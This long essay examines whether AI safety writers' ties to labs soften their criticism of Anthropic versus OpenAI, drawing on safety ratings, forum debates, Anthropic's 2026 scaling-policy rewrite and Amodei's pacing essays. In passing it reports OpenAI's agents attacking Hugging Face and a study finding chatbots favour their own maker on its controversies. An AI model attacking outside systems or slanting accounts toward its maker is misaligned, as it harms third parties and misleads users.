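The most direct test of the claim would be to count what AI safety writers have published about each lab and score it for harshness and for whom it blames, but nobody seems to have done this. The nearest attempt, on the Effective Altruism Forum, used AI to analyse a hand-picked set of essays and social media posts. It grouped them by their disagreements over the pace of progress, the economy, geopolitics and how hard it is to make AI safe, but not by which companies they criticised. The cases below are therefore only examples.

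### The campaigns against OpenAI

OpenAI has faced organised campaigns that criticise its chief executive, Sam Altman, by name. In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, an archive of press reports, documents and statements by former insiders. One part, on Altman's integrity, gathers accusations that he misled people who worked with him. The groups said they had received no money or help from OpenAI's competitors. The Midas Project monitors AI companies' safety promises, but the Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies in general, so part of the work came from outside the AI safety community.

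OpenAI's plan to free its business from the control of its nonprofit drew open letters. The company argued that it needed a more conventional structure to raise money and compete. In April 2025 a group that included former employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the change, arguing that a competitive advantage gained by giving up safeguards was unlikely to serve OpenAI's mission. In May OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control. In August more than 100 people signed a second letter, organised by the Midas Project, demanding details of the new structure. Later, during its court fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project.

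The April letter's signatories considered the argument from competition and rejected it, which counts against the view that the community excuses labs by pointing to the race. However, the community's ties to OpenAI had weakened by then. Many of the OpenAI staff best connected to the community had left for Anthropic, and directors from the community had tried and failed to remove Altman in 2023. People had less to lose by attacking OpenAI than in 2018, so Anthropic is a harder test of whether ties mute criticism.

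### Two essays against Anthropic

Two long essays from 2025 attack Anthropic's leaders by name. The first, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the company's leading researchers have in effect been "moderate accelerationists" since their time at OpenAI. Its author had supported research teams at AI Safety Camp, a training programme, and had already criticised responsible scaling policies. The author mentions no job at a lab or shares in one.

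The essay concentrates on eight people who worked together at OpenAI and went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic, and above all on Dario Amodei. It attacks the argument that someone else would have built large language models anyway. Google invented the underlying technology but did not race to scale it up until ChatGPT appeared, and Chinese companies started spending heavily only after that. The author relies on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, and guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Others followed quickly, which suggests that a race was easy to start, but does not show that Amodei's group had to start it.

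The same essay also gave a structural explanation, describing DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as three rounds of one pattern in which founders attract worried engineers and donors, come to depend on large technology companies, and then lose the trust of their early supporters. The author warned that this was "not a balanced analysis" and accepted that Anthropic had released its models less recklessly than OpenAI, but considered that a poor standard.

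The second essay, published in November 2025, called Anthropic untrustworthy. Its author runs two small nonprofits that work on AI governance and safety, according to the author's Alignment Forum profile. The essay mainly accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving supporters a false impression. Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, reportedly both understood from Anthropic that it had promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as more capable than its rivals. Some employees later said that holding back had been a priority at the time but never a commitment.

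The author also accused co-founder Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy work, of making a false statement about New York's RAISE Act, a bill on frontier AI. Clark had warned that its fines could threaten smaller companies, though the bill applied only to models trained with more than $100 million of computing. According to the essay, Anthropic also tried to weaken or kill SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, while telling its own staff that it cautiously supported the bill. The company had also removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise to plan for a pause, without mentioning this in the list of changes.

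Readers can check the last point by comparing the versions, but they can't verify much of the essay's new information about private conversations, because the author withheld names to protect the sources.

### How people with ties responded

The second essay started a long argument on LessWrong, and the participants' ties did not predict their views in any simple way. One of the sharpest objections came from someone who disclosed that about two thirds of their net worth was in OpenAI shares, which gave them a financial reason to welcome an attack on Anthropic. They complained that the author was trying to lower trust in Anthropic rather than work out what was true, and had not said what standard the company had failed or how other labs compared. They also thought the community had trusted labs too much in the past.

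An OpenAI employee was even friendlier, writing that despite working for a competitor they were glad Anthropic existed, and that neither company was untrustworthy. If ties soften criticism here, they may soften it for labs in general as well as for a person's own employer or investment.

A member of Anthropic's alignment team rated the essay's three main claims about SB 1047 as "complicated, false, and false". This employee had private evidence against the essay's claims and kept a written list of events that would make them resign. The list offers some reassurance about one person's integrity, but readers could not check either the employee's information or the essay's.

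Another participant thought Anthropic's leaders had been either dishonest or careless in predicting whether they would push the frontier, but also thought it was probably good that the company had pushed it. A simple harshness score would not capture both the criticism and the approval.

One commenter suggested that much of the disagreement depended on how likely people thought it was that AI would kill everyone, and a reader who had changed sides agreed. This reader thought that if the probability was low, Anthropic had done a lot of good by showing that a leading model could also be well behaved, but that if it was high, none of that mattered, because the company had sped up a technology that everyone should be pausing. This is a serious alternative to the explanation that ties mute criticism, because people who think the danger is small will both judge Anthropic more kindly and find it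 easier to work there.

In these examples, OpenAI faced letters with many signatures and an archive from two organisations, while individuals wrote the two essays on Anthropic. Groups may avoid criticising Anthropic together. The difference could equally be due to OpenAI's restructuring, which gave critics a deadline and two officials with the power to intervene.

### Do the safety ratings favour Anthropic?

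Ratings allow a closer comparison because they apply the same criteria to several companies. Anthropic ranks first in the two best-known ratings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit SaferAI, scores twelve companies' published safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and the median for all twelve was 18%.

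Each company's overall score is the average of four parts:

| Part of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% |

OpenAI leads on two of the four parts, and Anthropic's overall lead depends on its governance score. If the raters had given Anthropic 45% for governance instead of 49%, the two companies would have tied. A little leniency could therefore have decided first place, but it could not have turned a bad grade into a good one, because both companies earned only about a third of the points.

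The governance score also has a stated basis. Anthropic was the only company to describe in detail an executive responsible for risk, and it got 75% for that, against a median of zero. SaferAI published quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores, so an outsider who suspects favouritism can score the same passages again.

SaferAI has ties to Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that its main funder is the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and advises on the rating method. The newsletter found no published conflict-of-interest policy. It also reports that SaferAI cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, cuts that a rater trying to please Tallinn would be unlikely to make.

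Those cuts are weaker evidence than they look, because SaferAI's first ratings covered all of a company's public documents, while the later ones covered only its formal safety policy. Part of the fall may come from that change of method. In an earlier round that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Anthropic had 35% and OpenAI had the same 33%, a negligible difference. An earlier criticism by Siméon Campos, one of SaferAI's raters, is better evidence of independence. He wrote that responsible scaling policies, which Anthropic had pioneered, sold "a rosy and misleading picture of the risk landscape".

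A tie to a company can raise its grade even if the raters aren't lenient. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the safety policy of G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, and G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. A policy written with SaferAI's advice would naturally contain what SaferAI looks for, though the raters may have been kind to a company they had helped. Anthropic could benefit in a similar way from raters who learned what a safety policy should contain by reading Anthropic's. Using criteria from aviation and nuclear power limits this effect.

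### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades conduct more broadly. It asks a panel of academics and governance experts to judge companies in six areas, using public material and information from the companies. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies graded that winter had answered FLI's survey. Companies that answer can earn credit for good practices that companies that don't answer may also have.

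Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) ranked Anthropic first in summer 2025, with a C+, for reasons that included its alignment research, its trials with human participants on biological risk, and its policy at the time of not training on user data. That winter Anthropic had the best score in every area, according to Future of Life Institute. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reported that it came first again in July 2026 and that no company scored above C+.

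The Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded OpenAI above Anthropic on risk assessment because OpenAI ran a broader set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all received failing grades.

FLI is also linked to an early Anthropic investor, its co-founder Tallinn, but its largest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2024 FLI's president, Max Tegmark, publicly accused Anthropic of "a cynical procedural move" when it proposed amendments to SB 1047 that would have given more committees a chance to block the bill.

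The Future of Life Institute also criticised Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which weakened the company's commitment to pause. It told Anthropic to "reverse the RSP 3.0 walk-back on pause commitments" and restore the credibility of its promises. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* noted the related problem that some newer policies make a company's response to danger depend on what its competitors do.

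FLI advised OpenAI to take away its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. This advice targets executives more directly than FLI's advice to Anthropic does, but the difference may come from the companies' policies rather than a double standard, because OpenAI's rules gave its leaders that power.

### Leniency or better conduct?

Anthropic may get better grades because its ties earn it sympathy or because it behaves better. Under either explanation, we would expect Anthropic to come first and xAI, which has few friends in the community, to do badly. Some of the criticism of xAI rests on facts that anyone can verify. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although it had promised to share such results.

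Raters with no connection to Anthropic would help, if they judged the same conduct. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is an example of strict marking. It gave Anthropic no credit for empowering its trust and safety team, because the company had stated a general aim of advancing safety but the raters found no evidence about that team. Another method would be to remove company names from the policies before scoring. Experts would still recognise some policies by their contents, but a reader who didn't recognise a policy could score it without being influenced by loyalty to the company.

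The 2026 rewrite also offers a way to test SaferAI for leniency, since SaferAI rated the May 2025 version. Under its rules, vague or optional promises score lower than firm ones. It has also warned that companies which measure their risk against competitors' could weaken standards together. If it applies those rules consistently to the rewrite, Anthropic's scores on the criteria about pausing should fall. If they stay the same without a good explanation, leniency would become more plausible.

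### People who say they held back

Personal accounts can reveal criticism that people held back, which published criticism cannot. One LessWrong participant recalled asking several Anthropic employees at a social event why Moskovitz had believed the company would not advance the frontier. The employees agreed that it was odd, and then the conversation moved on. The participant later regretted letting the matter drop, calling it "an extremely big deal" and admitting to disappointment in themselves. It was hard to press an accusation at a friendly gathering, even though nobody had made any threats. The participant did eventually publish the accusation.

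The second essay's author also described holding back, though about a different organisation. For more than a month, the author did not plan to publish criticism of the group behind LessWrong, until a housemate argued for it. The author was about to join a writing programme that the group hosted, and did not want to use skills learned there against the hosts. The author published the post before the programme began. If someone this willing to make enemies delays criticism for such reasons, more cautious people probably do too.

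Contracts have also silenced people who wanted to speak. An Anthropic co-founder said that some old non-disparagement agreements were "unclear" about whether signers could mention the agreements. A former employee, whom Anthropic had since released from their agreement, replied that it had very explicitly forbidden them to reveal its existence or terms.

The testimony about grants comes closest to the double standard that critics suspect. A longtime organiser, whose group could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy, thought the funder had become fairly relaxed about criticism of OpenAI because the failed attempt to remove Altman had left no relationship to protect. Criticising Anthropic was "slightly risky", the organiser wrote, especially for someone who told it to stop, while mixing praise with criticism was safe. In the organiser's view, Open Philanthropy would never state such a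 rule, but people who didn't follow it would gradually get less money.

This organiser had a grievance, was describing other people's incentives, and called the account speculative. The organiser also thought that the funder had become more reasonable and that its worst failings were in other areas. Someone who knew AI policy work said that people close to Open Philanthropy felt pressure to check with others before they spoke, and that the funder had tried to hold back some people who wanted to warn policymakers, saying it worried they were too inexperienced. A third participant doubted that there was a blacklist, and suggested that the funder had few specialists in technical safety and saw few projects worth funding.

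Neither the organiser nor the policy specialist described toning down a particular criticism to keep a grant. But people who have done so have good reason not to admit it, and some may not have noticed. The first essayist described many people supporting Anthropic's safety work in public while others raised their worries in side conversations. We would see this if people were muting themselves, but also if supporters and doubters were simply different people.

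### A fairer comparison

An invented example shows how a systematic study could separate favouritism from other causes. Suppose that researchers collect articles about similar events at Anthropic and OpenAI, and score each for harshness from 0 (full approval) to 10 (total condemnation). Some of the writers have ties to Anthropic and the rest have no ties to either lab. The average scores are:

| Invented scores | On Anthropic | On OpenAI | Gap |
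|---|---|---|---|
| Writers tied to Anthropic | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Untied writers | 6 | 7 | 1 |

The tied writers are three points harsher on OpenAI than on Anthropic, but that alone proves little, because OpenAI may have behaved worse. They are also three points gentler on Anthropic than the untied writers are, but that isn't enough either, since they may be gentler people or less worried about AI. They are one point gentler on OpenAI too.

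The untied writers' gap of one point is an estimate of how much worse OpenAI's conduct was. The tied writers' gap is two points larger (3 − 1 = 2), which is a sign of favouritism towards Anthropic. If the tied writers had given Anthropic a 5, their gap would also have been one point. They would still have been gentler than the untied writers, but by the same amount for both labs, so there would be no sign of favouritism.

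Those two extra points could mean that ties make people softer on Anthropic or harder on its competitor. Scores for a third lab would help distinguish these explanations. If tied writers gave Google DeepMind a 4 and untied writers gave it a 5, tied writers would be one point gentler on both labs they had no stake in and three points gentler on Anthropic, which would suggest that ties make them softer on Anthropic.

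The method would miss a general sympathy for labs, like that of the OpenAI employee who defended Anthropic, because subtraction removes anything that affects every lab equally. It would also pick up some differences that ties did not cause. Researchers would therefore still need to compare writers with similar views of AI's dangers and score what they wrote before they had a tie.

*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) made a comparison of this kind with chatbots, using a plan registered in advance to test whether AI models discuss their own maker's controversies more favourably than other companies'. It found strong evidence that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek do, but none for models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. The result isn't evidence about human writers' loyalties, and researchers can't ask people the same questions over and over. But the community's forums contain years of dated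 posts, often with the writer's ties disclosed. A study could start by comparing what the same people wrote about the secret non-disparagement agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic, which came to light within about two months of each other in 2024. It would have to account for OpenAI's harsher terms.

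## Do the ties explain the preference for structural explanations?

After Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause in February 2026, a LessWrong commenter mocked what they saw as the company's attitude: "oh no, the incentives! it's a shame incentives can never be changed!" The commenter argued that if incentives really were forcing Anthropic to abandon things that human survival depended on, its leaders should be shouting for help, telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable, and no longer treating political will as outside their control. According to another comment in the same discussion, Dario Amodei was about to become a billionaire, as was Karnofsky through his marriage, yet people had written at length about the new policy without mentioning "the obvious financial conflicts of interest".

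Together these comments make the strongest version of the charge, which is that lab leaders blame incentives to excuse themselves and that a community with ties to them accepts the excuse. Neither comment offers evidence of anyone's motives.

Critics also use structural explanations against the community itself. The forum writer who compared effective altruism to Moloch warned readers that calling an outcome "emergent" should not obscure the fact that donors choose where to give and grantmakers choose whom to fund. A reader replied with a parable about a city that nobody had designed, in which "There is no one to confront."

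### Older than the ties

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, every team gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which is how much it minds another team winning.

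Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and both have an enmity of 1, so that losing is as bad as a disaster. If the leader takes 0.5 care, the other team can overtake it by taking just under 0.3. It would then have almost a 30% chance of getting 1, whereas losing would give it nothing. The leader is secure only if it cuts its care to 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80%. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can take 0.4 care, because the other team would gain no more by overtaking (0.2) than by losing (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). The chance of disaster falls to 60%. In general, the leader's care equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

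The model is a structural explanation because even careful people in this race would cut corners. But it also includes enmity, which describes the attitudes of the people racing. In the example, halving enmity cuts the risk by a quarter even though the competition stays the same. Anyone who uses the model to excuse a leader has to assume that the leader couldn't control their attitude to rivals.

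Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* followed in 2014. OpenAI was founded in 2015, Open Philanthropy made its grant in 2017, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after that, so ties to these labs could not have created the idea. The essay also offered the hope that people could build a superintelligence with human values, which could permanently end ruinous competition. That hope might appeal to someone thinking of starting a lab.

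Ties could still have made the idea more popular. Labs have a reason to repeat it, and people who know and like the labs' leaders have a reason to find it convincing. A simpler explanation for its spread is that the labs began to race visibly. ChatGPT's success led Google's leaders to declare a "code red" and merge their AI teams, and people naturally talk more about a race when they can see one. The community's stake in Anthropic grew over the same years, so we can't tell from the timing whether the ties or the race mattered more.

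### Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but describes it as likely enough to prepare for.

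In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic (2026) gave a somewhat different explanation, citing three problems that it together called "a structural challenge". Its tests could no longer show that the biological risks from its models were low, but couldn't show that they were high either. American politics had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards that the old policy required for future models might be impossible for one company to build alone. The research organisation RAND, for instance, had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

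The point about impossible safeguards doesn't justify the change by itself. Under the old policy, a company that could not build the safeguards was supposed to stop. The difficulty of building them justifies carrying on only if stopping would be worse, and Anthropic needs the argument about competitors to show that.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a personal post the same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He took "significant responsibility for this change" and said he had pushed for it for about a year. He said the main reason was design flaws in the old policy. He also rejected the standard structural explanation for the decision, saying he did not think of the race to powerful AI "as a coordination problem". This counts against the theory that ties lead people to blame structures, because few people have closer ties to Anthropic than he does.

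His argument still depended on other labs. He wrote that slowing down might be a good idea if the rest of the field could be relied on to do the same, which he thought implausible. He also expected a long "grey zone" in which a lab could neither show that its models were safe nor convince the public that they were dangerous. A lab that paused alone during that period would seem to be raising a false alarm.

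Karnofsky also wrote that under the old policy Anthropic's risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressures". He was describing preparations for rules that he thought the company could meet only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models almost as severely. Critics fear exactly this kind of distortion, where the consequences of a finding influence the finding. Anthropic responded by removing the rule that carried those consequences. That may make its risk assessments more honest, but they are now less likely to make the company pause or restrict its models.

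Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Its working definition of "highly capable" is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival, and when Anthropic is unsure about its competitors, it promises only to use its best judgement.

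### Amodei asks everyone to slow down

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive did part of what the LessWrong commenter had asked. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly and warned that commercial incentives could produce "a race to the bottom". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, having companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he also wanted companies to agree on voluntary safety standards in the meantime, because laws take time.

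Amodei had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He could easily have used the attack against OpenAI, his main competitor, but he wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss it as one company's failure, because similar though less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Loyalty to his own company would not normally lead him to offer a structural explanation that spared a rival, but this one was also convenient for Anthropic, which had its own incidents to explain.

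Amodei thought a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument does not rely on the race, and if he is right, competition isn't needed to explain why Anthropic kept going. But the argument only considers using a pause for research. Governments could also have used one to write laws, and Amodei himself now lists public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down.

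The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his plan within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. That suggests the labs had not agreed partly because nobody at the top had asked for an agreement. But endorsements are easy to give, and President Trump refused. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and reports that the Chinese leader Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The labs also need government help to agree on some limits, because competition law may forbid them to do so alone. So the leaders had more influence than the argument about incentives implied, but they also faced real obstacles outside their companies.

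In November, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to propose legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. He still thought a full pause was neither feasible nor desirable. But he opened with something close to an individual explanation, writing that how dangerous AI becomes is largely up to its builders and the societies that govern it.

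### When is "they would do it anyway" a reason?

Someone who gives this reason has to be right that the others would go ahead without them at about the same speed. They also have to show that taking part improves the outcome, because someone else's doing a dangerous thing doesn't by itself justify joining them.

Whether a careful lab should take part depends heavily on whether it speeds up its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless lab's AI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careful lab's 4%. If the careful lab stays out, the risk is 10%. If it takes part and has an even chance of getting there first, the average risk is 7%, so taking part looks right. But if taking part rushes both labs and raises each one's risk by half, to 15% and 6%, the average becomes 10.5%. In this example, the careful lab does more harm than good once it raises both risks by more than about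 43%.

Amodei accepts that the effect exists, writing that Anthropic can influence other labs more when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He gave no estimate of how much, and nobody else seems to have a good one. His theory of a "race to the top" makes the problem harder to dismiss. He tells recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices won them over, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. If Anthropic's example influences safety that much, its product launches probably also influence how fast its rivals move.

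It also matters whether the speaker helped to create the situation. A person who helped start a race can later be trapped in it, but can hardly describe it as something that just happened to them. According to Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, Amodei argued while working there, after GPT-2, that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately.

Some of these arguments are about competition between countries rather than companies. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but considers his claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated". To demonstrate it, Amodei would need to say which capabilities China might lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would give a country military dominance.

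A preprint by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, treats a rival's behaviour as something that can change. Its two players weigh the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI and the chance that there is no prize. Depending on these values, both pause, both race, both want to pause but fear being exploited, or the leader pauses while the follower races. The newspaper's columnist thought Amodei's essay assumed the last case, since it asks for export controls to hold China back while America slows down. In the model, however, the follower stops racing when it comes to see catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. The columnist counted three paragraphs on chips in the essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

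METR proposed a practical test in 2023, when it and Karnofsky were developing the idea of responsible scaling policies. It suggested that a policy could let a company continue its work if competitors' work posed an unacceptable risk and the company had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using this exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

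Under that test, a company could cite the race as a reason only if it also made an embarrassing public admission. Version 3.0 is less demanding. Anthropic promises to report the gaps between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the whole industry, but it doesn't have to declare that its work is unsafe or show that it has tried everything else. Karnofsky now thinks METR's wording was based on an overestimate of how clearly tests would reveal danger. That is a fair objection to requiring a company to declare an "immediate" catastrophe, but a weaker one to requiring it to show what else it has tried.

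### Four explanations compared

People with ties to labs might favour structural explanations for at least four reasons, which lead to different predictions:

| Reason | People without ties | People whose ties change | Treatment of rival labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money or friendship | Blame leaders more often | Blame structures more after gaining a tie, and less after losing it | Tied people blame a rival's leaders but their own lab's incentives |
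| Selection | Blame leaders more often | Keep their views, which they held before the tie | Much the same for every lab |
| Honest theory | Blame structures as often, if they see the incentives the same way | Change their views only with the evidence | The same for every lab |
| Strategy to keep access | Blame leaders more often, unless they need the labs' cooperation | Speak more bluntly once they no longer need access | Gentle towards any lab whose cooperation they need |

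Some people without ties also use structural explanations. Dave Karpf has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos and has no known tie to a lab. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom and called companies racing for customers and investors "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Structural explanations can therefore persuade people who have nothing to gain from them, but nobody has measured whether such people hold them as often as people with ties do.

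Even if a count found a large difference, selection could explain it. People who fear AI almost have to believe that others would build it anyway in order to work at a lab, and Carlsmith called this the only serious justification for building superintelligence. Suppose that half of 1,000 researchers believe it, and that 20% of the believers but only 5% of the others join a lab. The labs then employ 100 believers and 25 others, so 80% of their researchers blame the race, compared with 46% of those outside, even though joining a lab changed nobody's mind.

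The evidence on people whose ties changed is mixed. Jacob Coxon kept his largely structural view after he resigned from Anthropic, which fits sincere belief or selection better than financial influence. Karnofsky's views also look steadier than a comparison of his 2024 and 2025 statements on pausing suggests. In a report on "if-then commitments" that he wrote before joining Anthropic, he proposed "escape clauses" for companies whose competitors ignored the rules. The job therefore didn't give him the idea, but he was already married to an Anthropic founder, and that tie could have influenced him.

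Amodei's position changed more. In 2022 he said that Anthropic should build models close to the state of the art but not race ahead of other labs. By 2026 Anthropic was among the leaders, and he argued that leading gave it more influence over safety. His fortune had also grown enormously by then, so the change fits the money explanation. But he had seen other labs copy some of Anthropic's practices, and that evidence could have changed his mind.

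The timing of the argument inside Anthropic looks worse. One longtime critic recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the Responsible Scaling Policy bound the company. Karnofsky replied that he had always presented such policies as a route to regulation, with exceptions, and the critic agreed that Karnofsky himself had been clear. But competitors existed in 2023 too. Employees stressed the commitment while it was easy to keep, and the company pointed to competitors when keeping it threatened to become difficult. An employee defending the change said that the plan had relied on governments turning such policies into law, which now seemed extremely unlikely. That is a real change in circumstances, though it also favoured the company.

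The treatment of rival labs doesn't settle the question either. Amodei blamed the whole industry for an incident at OpenAI, while Todor Markov, after moving to Anthropic, attacked Sam Altman's character. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger widely read in the community, takes competition seriously but still holds Anthropic's leaders to account. He asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* how far the company had broken its promises. Mowshowitz (2026) later complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

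Strategy probably explains some public restraint, since METR admitted to it and Coxon described it among lab executives. It accounts less well for the preference for structural explanations. People who want access to a lab have to avoid insulting its leaders, but they could do that by saying nothing about blame.

Sincere belief and selection seem to explain most of the preference for structural explanations, because the preference is older than the ties and people without ties share it. Money and friendship more plausibly affect when people use these explanations and how hard they question a leader who uses them.

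### Structural does not mean lenient

A critic can blame the race without excusing the labs' leaders, contrary to what the charge assumes. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) used the race as a reason not to trust Amodei, whose company was then winning it. He argued that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest could never align, and noted that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Karpf concluded that the industry could not restrain itself. He also rejected Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators with bank supervisors, because the supervisors have the threat of serious government penalties behind them.

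A structural explanation can lead to harsher demands than an individual one, because the remedy is rules with penalties for every lab, including those run by the critic's friends. Anthropic concludes in its own policy that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether each frontier developer's safety case is good enough.

A structural explanation is lenient when it leads to no call for change. The commenter who mocked Anthropic's "incentives" was objecting to treating them as unchangeable, and might have accepted the same analysis if it had come with a loud demand to change the rules. A defender replied that the new policy was an effort to change them, since under it Anthropic publishes the risks of its models, describes what the whole industry ought to do and invites outside experts to criticise the company. These are useful steps, but Anthropic can take all of them without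 slowing down. Amodei's legislation would be a greater burden on Anthropic, depending on how strict the speed limit was and whether its competitors were already slower.

The charge also depends on critics who name leaders being independent, which they may not be. If the public decides that Altman is uniquely reckless, Anthropic may gain customers and staff, and so may Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company and has sued OpenAI. Markov's account of Altman may be accurate, but he had more reason to blame Altman than the race, because blaming the race would have implicated his own employer, Anthropic.

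So how often someone names executives is a poor measure of their independence. A better one is whether they would accept the same standard for the lab they like best.

### Silence and alarm

Many in the Trump administration make nearly the opposite accusation, that effective altruism "fuels unfounded and exaggerated fears" about AI, of the kind Amodei is known for, according to an AFP explainer in The Standard. The explainer named no official, but it described the same ties between Amodei and Karnofsky that other critics blame for the AI safety community's silence.

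After Amodei's September essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answered with the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them. On that view, a leading lab might welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Alberto noted that some readers took the essay for marketing before Anthropic's share sale, while China's Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Kevin Bass similarly claimed that Anthropic uses fear to raise its share price.

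A person can exaggerate the danger of AI and still go easy on Anthropic, because how they describe the technology is separate from how they describe its builders. So the same ties could explain both alarm and silence, although that makes almost anything a tied person says seem to confirm the ties' influence. Exaggerating the danger while going easy on the company would even suit Anthropic, because it presents the product as enormously powerful and its makers as the people to trust with it. Carlsmith and Evan Hubinger both gave high estimates of the danger while crediting Anthropic's good intentions.

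If both accusations were true, people with lab ties would sound more alarmed than similar people without them, and they would also be gentler towards the leaders. The evidence mostly contradicts the idea that ties make people sound more alarmed. MIRI and PauseAI US, which campaign against the labs, are more alarmed than Anthropic is. Eliezer Yudkowsky began warning about AI in the 2000s, before any of today's frontier labs existed. Coxon said that executives play down their fears in public.

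The accusation of alarmism makes more sense as a claim about ties to the movement than about ties to the labs. People with the same friends, donors and worldview can talk each other into excessive fear even if they own no stock in a lab. Some of them could also be too kind to Anthropic because they know its founders. Whether the fear is excessive depends on how dangerous AI is, which nobody can determine by studying people's friendships or investments.

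Some critics may also stay quiet because they fear being called alarmist. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's warnings get it "accused of hype", and people who expect officials to dismiss them as doomsayers have a reason to sound measured, even if no lab has ever paid them.
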